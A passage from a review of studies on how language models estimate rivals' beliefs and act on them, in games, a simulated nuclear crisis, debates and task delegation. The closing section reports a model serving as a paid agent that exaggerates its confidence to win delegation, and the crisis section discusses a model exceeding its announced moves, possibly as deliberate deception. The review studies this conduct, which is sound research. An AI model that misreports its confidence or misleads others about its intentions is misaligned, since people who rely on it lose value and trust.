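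Some of these losses may have little to do with the rival. The payoffs were drawn at random, so in half of all games one move is better whatever the rival does. In Sobotka and colleagues' example prompt, B earns 9.6 instead of 4.2 if the rival chooses A, and 7.9 instead of 4.4 if the rival chooses B. A model that chooses A here has failed to compare the payoffs, and a better estimate of the rival would not help it. In the other half of the games, its estimate of the rival's move only has to fall on the right side of a threshold, and counting the rival's past moves would often be enough.

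The models also preferred the letter A. They often gave the best reply to the decoded estimate a probability above 0.9 when that reply was A, but a much lower probability when it was B. Changing the labels showed that the preference was for the letter, not for the option listed first. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise payoffs.

Sobotka and colleagues tested whether the decoded estimate affects the move by shifting the model's internal state in the direction the probe had identified. In about 70% of matrix-game trials, this brought the model's choices closer to those it would make against the rival suggested by the change. Chance would give 50%, which was roughly the rate for gpt-oss in poker. The estimate may influence moves only weakly, or the probe may have found only part of what the model uses.

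Good moves did not always require good estimates. In some games, the prompt said that the rival was one of two types:

- If the types differed only in how often they chose A, probes of the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time.
- If each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65%.
- If the model had to work out each type's behaviour from its payoffs, accuracy stayed level or fell further.

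Yet the larger models chose the best reply most often in the last case. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models responded directly to the rival's past moves without first identifying its type.

The prompts asked only for a move, so these results mostly concern models that answer without writing out their reasoning. Probing also requires access to a model's internal state, which the developers of closed models do not provide, so Sobotka and colleagues could compare only the stated beliefs of those models with their moves. They found a smaller gap in these models. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap mostly disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

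### Predicting a rival and adapting to it

In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* (2025), Riemer and colleagues distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what another agent will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt by responding well to that agent's behaviour. They argue that tests of literal theory of mind can reveal little about functional theory of mind. For example, a player of matching pennies may correctly predict that its rival will show heads and still show the losing side of its own coin.

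An agent can also respond well to a rival it has misread. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it moves. The model played 250 prisoner's dilemma games of 30 rounds each. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The model saw the last ten rounds, and the prompt gave a 70% chance that the game would continue after each round.

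The rival followed one of five strategies. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the model's previous move. Grim cooperates until the model defects, then defects forever. The other three strategies are to always cooperate, to always defect and to choose at random. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers interrupted it with two multiple-choice questions, one about the rival's strategy and one about the model's next move. They recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. The last two columns of the table show the average probability the model assigned to the best move, not the share of rounds in which it made that move.

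| Rival | Best move | Rival identified after reasoning | Best move before reasoning | Best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Defect | 88% | 0.27 | 0.83 |
| Always defects | Defect | 96% | 0.34 | 0.94 |
| Random | Defect | 26% | 0.32 | 0.87 |
| Grim | Depends on whether the model has defected | 21% | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperate | 51% | 0.71 | 0.35 |

Against the random rival, the model identified the strategy only slightly more often than random guessing among five answers would, yet it gave the best move, defection, a probability of 0.87. Defecting against this rival earns an average of 3 points a round, while cooperating earns 1.5. The rival does not retaliate, so defecting does not reduce later payoffs. Defection is also best against a rival that always cooperates or always defects, so a model can confuse these three rivals without losing points,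 as long as the mistake does not change its action.

An agent can lose many points if it confuses tit-for-tat with a rival that always defects. With a 70% chance of each further round, cooperating with tit-for-tat from the start earns 10 points on average, while defecting throughout earns about 7.3. Even after both sides have defected, returning to cooperation earns an average of 7 points against tit-for-tat, compared with 3.3 for continuing to defect, but it earns nothing against a rival that always defects.

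The model made this mistake more often as defections accumulated, partly because of its own play. If both sides defected in all ten rounds shown to the model, tit-for-tat looks exactly like a rival that always defects. The model could have distinguished the two by cooperating once, which would have given up one point in that round.

Lack of evidence does not explain all the errors. In 94.6% of the rounds against tit-for-tat where the model's final identification was wrong, it had identified the strategy correctly earlier in its reasoning. In one of these rounds, it settled on tit-for-tat, then reread an old defection in the record and changed its answer.

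Much of the model's success may also have a simpler explanation, which is that reasoning made it more likely to defect in general. Against every rival that can be compared in the table, it leaned towards cooperation before reasoning and towards defection afterwards. It identified tit-for-tat about as often before reasoning (49%) as after (51%), but its probability of cooperating with that rival fell by half. A player that had simply learned to defect would look well adapted to three of these five rivals. The model did adapt to some extent, since after reasoning it was less likely to defect against tit-for-tat (0.65) than against the three rivals that never respond to its moves (0.83 to 0.94).

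Within a round, the model's belief about its rival usually settled before its choice of move. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube take this as evidence that the belief helps guide the move. They did not change the belief to see whether the move would change too, so the timing supports their interpretation but does not prove it.

### Better play without better beliefs

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) used rivals whose beliefs are known exactly. In their hide-and-seek game, which is equivalent to matching pennies, the seeker tries to match the hider's choice, and the winner of each round takes 1 point from the loser. Some of the rivals are theory-of-mind (ToM) programs, which predict the language model's choices. The simplest, ToM0, learns how often the model chooses each place. ToM1 and ToM2 treat the model as a learner trying to predict them. Because the rivals are programs,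 the researchers can read each one's probability of choosing each place and its prediction of the model's choice.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples that showed the best reply to the rival's actual move. Before training, it lost an average of 13.5 points as seeker and 14.4 as hider in a 50-round match against ToM2. Afterwards, it gained 2.3 as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider, close to the average of 0 that a player would get in either role by tossing a coin every round. The untrained seeker won only about 18 rounds in 50, so ToM2 must have been predicting its moves. Training may mainly have made the model harder to predict, rather than better at understanding its rival.

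Xie and colleagues tested the model's beliefs more directly with another version that they had trained to write a prediction before each move. This version also played better after training. When asked how likely the rival thought the model was to choose a given place, it had a mean squared error of 0.016, higher than the 0.011 it would have had by always answering 50%. The test used only six short matches, but it gives no sign that the model had learned to track the rival's beliefs.

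Some of what the model learned in training did not carry over to another opponent. The version trained only on moves scored 1.9 as seeker against GPT-5.4, but −14.7 as hider. Larger models did not always do better. Without training, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did worse than the 3-billion-parameter one against ToM2 in both roles.

Writing down a prediction first did not reliably improve scores. It raised GPT-5.4's score as hider against ToM2 by 9 points, but its effect on the seeker's score was too small to distinguish from chance. Against a rival that repeats a winning move and changes a losing one, Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 to 32 points lower when it had to write a prediction. The Qwen comparison used older runs, whose prompts and settings may also have differed.

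Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the rival's next move as a probability. The forecasts became accurate when the prompt named the rival's type and settings. Without this information, the error rose from 0.012 to 0.052. After further training in which half the examples omitted the information, the error was about a third lower than after the same amount of training on examples that always included it. Forecasts improved against ToM1 and ToM2 but got worse against ToM0.

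The researchers tested GPT-5.4's ability to infer a rival's beliefs separately from its ability to use them. For 54 decisions from six recorded matches, they gave the model either its own estimate of what the rival expected or the true value. It chose the best action 36 times (66.7%) with its own estimate and 52 times (96.3%) with the true value. It did worse with values taken from other matches, so the content of the belief mattered, not just its presence in the prompt.

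The rival's true belief nearly determines the model's best move. If the rival is hiding and expects the model to look on the left, it will probably hide on the right, so the model should look there. Working out the rival's belief from its past moves is much harder. In a larger test with 24 matches, GPT-5.4's reports of that belief had an error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 for always answering 50%. Better predictions were possible, because a predictor trained on similar matches forecast the rival's moves with about a third of GPT-5.4's error, but GPT-5.4 had no such training.

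GPT-5.4 did not show a belief-action gap in this setting. In a pilot that tested three ways of asking for a forecast, its choice matched its own forecast in all 54 decisions with each method. It had trouble making the forecast itself. Llama had closer to the opposite problem in the matrix games, where its internal state supported much better play than it produced.

A model can make moves that match its forecasts and still play badly. After one course of reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for good answers, Qwen2.5-7B's moves agreed with its stated predictions more than 99% of the time. Its predictions were still worse than always saying 50%, and it lost an average of 4.4 points per match.

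Xie and colleagues scored forecasts separately from moves because a poor forecast can still lead to the right move. They tested supplied beliefs on recorded matches, where the model's choices could not influence the rival, so the results do not show how much GPT-5.4 would gain from such beliefs in live play.

### Confidence at the moment of capture

A model that acts only when it is confident enough needs that confidence to be accurate when it acts. In *Confident at the moment of action*, Joshi (2026) tested whether it is, using Regent Chess, a game he designed. Each player has one piece called the Regent and loses if the rival captures it. The king is the Regent at first, but from the fourth turn a player can secretly make another piece the Regent, and can do so again after 15 more moves. On every turn, the model chose a move and estimated how likely various enemy pieces were to be the Regent.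 The software recorded which piece was actually the Regent.

Joshi mainly tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which he chose because it was cheap. In 62 captures, the model had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being the Regent, and it was right once. Its Brier score at captures was 0.1445, while giving every surviving enemy piece the same chance would have scored 0.0203. The model did about seven times worse than this uniform guess in each of two separate batches of games.

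Beliefs measured at captures are a biased sample of the model's beliefs. Players tend to capture pieces that the other side has left exposed, and an exposed piece is less likely to be the Regent. The uniform guess is not adjusted for this, and the result is little evidence of how often the model's confident beliefs are right when it captures nothing. But the model could see which pieces were exposed, so the bias does not justify its confidence. Its beliefs were also worse than the uniform guess across all turns after the Regent could first have moved, though by a smaller margin.

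The model may have had no way to find the Regent. Against this opponent, a program with a fixed policy, no method Joshi tried reliably beat a uniform guess once the rules no longer determined the answer, not even a tracker with access to the game's internal state. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned poorly about the opponent. But a calibrated player in the same position would have spread its probability over many pieces, and the model often put most of it on one.

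The model's overconfidence may be general rather than specific to hidden information. Joshi cites a benchmark that ranked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the worst calibrated of 15 models. He replies that about 99% of the gap between the model and the uniform guess came from the confident captures, whereas a generally overconfident model would do badly everywhere. This reply is not fully convincing because the Brier score squares errors, so confident mistakes would account for most of the gap with any overconfident forecaster.

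Joshi also tested three other models, one of them with two different limits on how much it could write. The samples are so small that most of the differences could be due to chance.

| Model | Confident captures that were correct |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lower limit | 7 of 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, higher limit | 4 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 |

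Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's captures often had little connection with its stated beliefs. It made 91 captures after naming at least two pieces as possible Regents, and only 24 of those captures took a piece it had named. Many of the captures may have been ordinary chess, since winning a knight is useful whether or not it is the Regent. In one game, the model gave one piece a 70% chance of being the Regent and another 20%, then captured a third piece for tactical reasons. That piece was the Regent, and the model won.

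## Language models forecasting others in crises, debates and delegation

In many conflicts, a model has to predict what another agent will decide, as well as estimate fixed facts such as a rival's card. In three studies, researchers asked models for such predictions but did not always have a true value to compare them with.

| Setting | What the model estimates | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear crisis | The rival's next move | The move the program records |
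| Debate | Its own chance of winning | Known only as an average over both sides |
| Delegation | The chance that a user will hand over a task | Fixed by the user's decision rule |

### Forecasts in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. That made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models went through three stages without seeing what the other was doing:

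1. **Reflection.** The model assesses the situation, the rival's credibility and its own ability to forecast.
2. **Forecast.** It names the move it expects from the rival and says whether its confidence is high, medium or low.
3. **Choice.** It announces a move, then chooses one, which may be different.

The models chose from 30 moves, described to them only in words. Payne gave each move points, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a first tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war. He measured forecast errors in these points.

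| Model | Average error | Average bias | Within 50 points | Too low by 200 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 6 too high | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 43 too low | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 55 too high | 51% | 8% |

Payne's main text attributes the average errors to the nine games without a deadline. His appendix gives the same figures for the whole tournament, and the number of forecasts suggests that the appendix is right. With two players forecasting each turn, the tournament's 329 turns would produce 658 forecasts, and the averages cover about 650. They therefore can't show that the models forecast better without a deadline.

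The averages also depend on which opponents each model faced. Neighbouring moves are about 10 points apart in conventional war but often 100 or more apart in nuclear war, so a model's errors against a cautious rival are small even if it misreads that rival. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted 40 turns and supplied 80 of its roughly 280 forecasts, and neither side went above 125 points. If those 80 forecasts were off by 20 points on average, GPT-5.2's average error against the other two models was about 128, compared with 97 overall. Payne calls the models generally accurate, but his table has no simple baseline, such as the error from assuming that the rival will repeat its last move.

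GPT-5.2's tendency to underestimate its rivals is clearer. When it guessed too low, it was off by an average of 135 points, less than Claude (172) or Gemini (179). If these averages cover every underestimate, they imply that GPT-5.2 guessed too low in about 52% of its forecasts, compared with 23% for Claude and 26% for Gemini.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models, and Payne gives two explanations that are hard to reconcile. The first is that it kept predicting restraint from rivals that then escalated. The second is that it predicted their aggression precisely but held back because it had been trained to avoid escalation, in which case better forecasts would not have helped. Holding back would be a belief-action gap only if GPT-5.2 was trying to win territory. If it gave more weight to avoiding nuclear war, it might have acted sensibly on correct beliefs.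 Payne could distinguish between the two explanations by giving GPT-5.2 the rival's actual next move, much as Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 its rival's true belief in hide-and-seek.

### Failures under deadlines

In the other 12 games, the side with more territory at a fixed turn won. GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in these games and won six of its eight against other models. Its rivals often did not predict this. In one game, Claude was close to total victory with two turns left and interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration (250 points), but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities (850 points) and won.

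Gemini made two larger errors, but a rule of the simulation exaggerates them. Any move at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of an "accident" that raised it by one to three steps, and the simulation did not tell the rival. In one game, Gemini forecast all-out conventional war (100). GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes (725), but an accident raised the move to strategic nuclear war (1,000). Gemini's forecast was therefore 900 points below the recorded move but only 625 below the one GPT-5.2 chose. In the other game, Gemini forecast a nuclear threat (350) and GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950), which an accident also raised to 1,000. In his notes on these two forecasts, Payne describes GPT-5.2 as choosing strategic nuclear war, although he explains elsewhere that it never did.

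If Payne scored forecasts against the recorded moves, these two accidents added only about 2 points to Gemini's average error. But accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Because accidents can only raise a move, even a model that predicted its rival's intended moves perfectly would sometimes seem to underestimate its rival. The accident rule applied to all three models, so it is unlikely to explain why only GPT-5.2 guessed too low on average.

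Before one of its failed forecasts, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a real strike. Payne concludes that Gemini saw the danger but could not work it into its forecast, but this doesn't follow, because each forecast names only one move. A model that gives a threat a 40% chance and a strike a 30% chance should still forecast the threat. If Payne had asked for probabilities, he could have calculated a Brier score and distinguished a reasonable forecast that turned out wrong from a bad one.

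Payne attributes GPT-5.2's change to the deadlines, but the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In two of the four scenarios with deadlines, the player's state faced destruction, and the instructions for one of these included the statement that success "requires decisive nuclear action". GPT-5.2 may have been responding to these instructions instead of the time limit, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two. He also mentions early rounds of the first-strike scenario, without an enforced deadline, in which GPT-5.2 still held back. Those rounds would support his view, but his list of the tournament's open-ended games doesn't include them. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would be a better test.

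The number of games is also small. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of four games in one group and six of eight in the other. If its six wins had fallen at random among those 12 games, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Payne says that 21 games are too few to be statistically confident in all the findings.

### Mistaking a strategy for a lack of control

Claude matched its announcements in 84% of its moves below 200 points, but exceeded them in 70% of its moves between 200 and 500 points and 60% of those above 500. In a game it went on to lose, GPT-5.2 attributed this pattern to "poor self-calibration". It wrote that Claude either failed to foresee how others would interpret its moves or could not control its own escalation.

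Payne sees this as self-projection. He argues that GPT-5.2 valued consistency, so it could not imagine a rival breaking its word on purpose. But in another passage he quotes, GPT-5.2 wrote that Claude would skip steps on the escalation ladder "when it suits them", so it could evidently attribute a deliberate strategy to a rival, even if it did not always do so.

The evidence that Claude planned these surprises is also weaker than Payne suggests. Accidents were too rare to explain most of them, and the pattern looks systematic. But the prompt required Claude to explain why it went further than it expected its *rival* to go, and Claude does this in the passage Payne quotes as its admission. It does not say there that it meant its announcement to mislead.

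Whether a rival cannot control itself or deceives on purpose may not matter much for forecasting, since either kind will exceed its announcements again. GPT-5.2 could therefore have made good forecasts from a false account of Claude's mind. The difference does matter for choosing a response, because a clearer warning might restrain a clumsy rival but not a deceptive one.

### Self-assessment on request

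Payne's appendix shows that the prompts required the models to assess their rivals, although he writes that they did so "unprompted". In every turn, each model had to rate its own forecasting, its judgment of the rival's honesty and its ability to reason about its own reasoning, and to rate the rival on the same three abilities. The models chose what to write, but the fact that they wrote about other minds shows little about whether they would do so without being asked.

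The prompts also supplied some of the conclusions. Payne reports that the models' descriptions of each other "emerged organically", citing, for example, GPT-5.2's view of Gemini as erratic, dramatic and dangerously tolerant of risk. But the prompt for players facing the state with the larger army already described its leader as erratic, prone to dramatic gestures and having a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk. GPT-5.2 referred to this "leadership profile" in its answer, so it was at least partly repeating its prompt.

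Payne bases his claim that the models are self-aware mainly on quotations from them. GPT-5.2, for example, wrote that it could judge its own uncertainty but had not used this to improve its forecasts. His discussions of self-awareness and forecast accuracy do not compare the models' self-ratings with their forecast errors. The comparison would be easy, since he recorded both and has published the results. If a model can judge how well it forecasts, its errors should be smaller in the turns where it rates itself highly.

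Models may also struggle to distinguish between different kinds of human opponents. Payne cites an experiment by Lamparth and co-workers that compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts and did not meaningfully account for differences between opponents.

### Debates that both sides expect to win

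*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured how likely models thought they were to win debates against each other. Ten models available in early 2025, including o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, debated six policy questions. Each side gave an opening speech, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each one privately estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Each row of the table covers 60 debates.

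| Opponent | Average after opening | Average after closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with the chance stated as 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% |

When different models debated, the two sides' final estimates added up to about 167% on average. This is strong mutual optimism, but the models were not offered a settlement they could refuse and lost nothing by being wrong. The experiment therefore measured their estimates but not any decision that a wrong estimate could have made worse.

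Prasad and Nguyen could not determine who had really won the debates. They tried a jury of six AI judges, but the judges were unanimous in only 38% of the debates, and the side opposing the motion won 72% of the time for no clear reason. They therefore rely mainly on debates between copies of the same model, in which they take each side's true chance of winning to be exactly 50%. But if opposing a motion is an advantage, the copy on that side has a better than even chance.

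The main result holds despite this problem because every debate has one winner. The two sides' true chances of winning must add up to 100%, so they average 50% whichever side has the advantage. The average estimate of 72.9% was therefore about 23 points too high, even though nobody knows how wrong any particular debater was. For the same reason, the average should not have risen during the debate, though one side may have had good reason to become more confident.

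The prompts may have caused part of the rise in confidence. They required the models to include passages on "Why We Prevail" and "Why We Win" in their rebuttals, and the models then estimated their chances of winning. When Prasad and Nguyen told models in a separate test to also consider why the opponent could win, average confidence rose by only 3 points, from 67% to 70%. People might also overrate a case they have just argued. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average.

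The numbers may not measure belief accurately either. The researchers called them bets and told models to think of them as dollar amounts. Someone who is 55% sure of winning an even bet and wants to maximise expected winnings should stake the full 100 dollars, so a high bet doesn't necessarily reflect high confidence. In some debates, the models' private notes also contained an estimate that differed from their bet.

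Describing the opponent had little effect on the opening estimates. In another version, the researchers told models that they faced a "highly skilled debater", although the opponent was still a copy. Their opening confidence averaged 63.9%, almost the same as when they were told the opponent was their equal. It then rose less during the debate, by 6.7 points instead of 11.1. The opening average came close to 50% only when the researchers explicitly told models that their chance of winning was 50%.

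### A wrong belief that makes a model more honest

In these debates, an overestimate had no consequences. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) studied a case in which a model's belief about someone else affects what it tells them. A user has a task that she can do herself or pay an AI agent to do. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed, and reports high or low confidence. It is paid whenever she delegates, even if it fails, so it has a reason to exaggerate its confidence.

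The user doesn't know how honest or able the agent is, so she delegates if she judges its chance of success to be high enough. Suppose a completed task is worth 100 to her, doing it herself costs 50 and the agent charges 20. Doing it herself leaves her with 50, while delegating gives her, on average, 100 times the chance of success, minus 20, so she should delegate if she thinks that chance is above 70%. If the agent fails, she may trust it less next time, but if she does the task herself, she doesn't learn what the agent would have done.

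Arghal and colleagues prove that a selfish agent will not always report honestly in a game with two rounds. If it did, the user would put any failure after a high report down to bad luck. The agent could then exaggerate without harming its reputation, so it would. How much it exaggerates depends on how secure its reputation is:

- If the user would still trust it after a failure, the agent should claim high confidence every time.
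- If one failure would lose her trust, it should do so every time only if it cares enough about the current fee compared with the next one.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and told it its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from misjudging its own ability. The user was a program that followed the theory exactly, so the researchers could observe the truth about the user, the model's estimate of the user and the report the model chose. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight on the current fee, the model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

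The model exaggerated on only 71.6% of the tasks where the theory predicts that the agent always will. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to two wrong beliefs about the user. They asked the model what it expected to earn from each report, and its answers implied an average probability of 0.678 that she would delegate after a high report, when she was certain to do so. It also expected less than half of the next fee in cases where its reputation was secure and it was sure to receive the full amount. Both beliefs gave the model less reason to exaggerate, because it underestimated the chance that a false claim would work and overestimated the risk to its reputation if the claim was exposed.

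The model's reports showed little sign of a gap between these beliefs and its actions. When its two expected payoffs differed, it chose the report with the higher one in 95% of cases. When the researchers put its stated expectations about the next fee into the theory's decision rule, the rule also reproduced how the model's exaggeration changed as the current fee became more important.

This doesn't prove that the beliefs caused the restraint. A model trained not to lie might avoid some false claims because of that training and report expected payoffs that justify the choice. To test this, researchers could tell the model how the user will respond. If Arghal and colleagues are right, the model should exaggerate more once its estimate of the user's response is accurate.

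The incentive to exaggerate also affected the confidence the model reported on real tasks. When it answered multiple-choice mathematics questions outside the game, its average confidence was 82.2% and its accuracy was 72.6%, a gap of 9.6 points. Inside the game, the gap doubled to 19.2 points. Its confidence also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. On average, it was 28.5 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones outside the game, and 13.9 points higher inside it.

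Despite the model's restraint, Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took its reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent. Learning exactly how the model exaggerates would let her recover only 29% of that loss. She could not recover the rest because the model gives the same high report for many easy and hard tasks, and understanding its motives would not help her tell them apart.

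Suspicion can also hurt the user. If every agent is selfish but more than 73% of them are able, a user who takes reports at face value does better on average than one who understands the exaggeration but misjudges how many agents are honest and able. The suspicious user turns down agents that would probably have succeeded.
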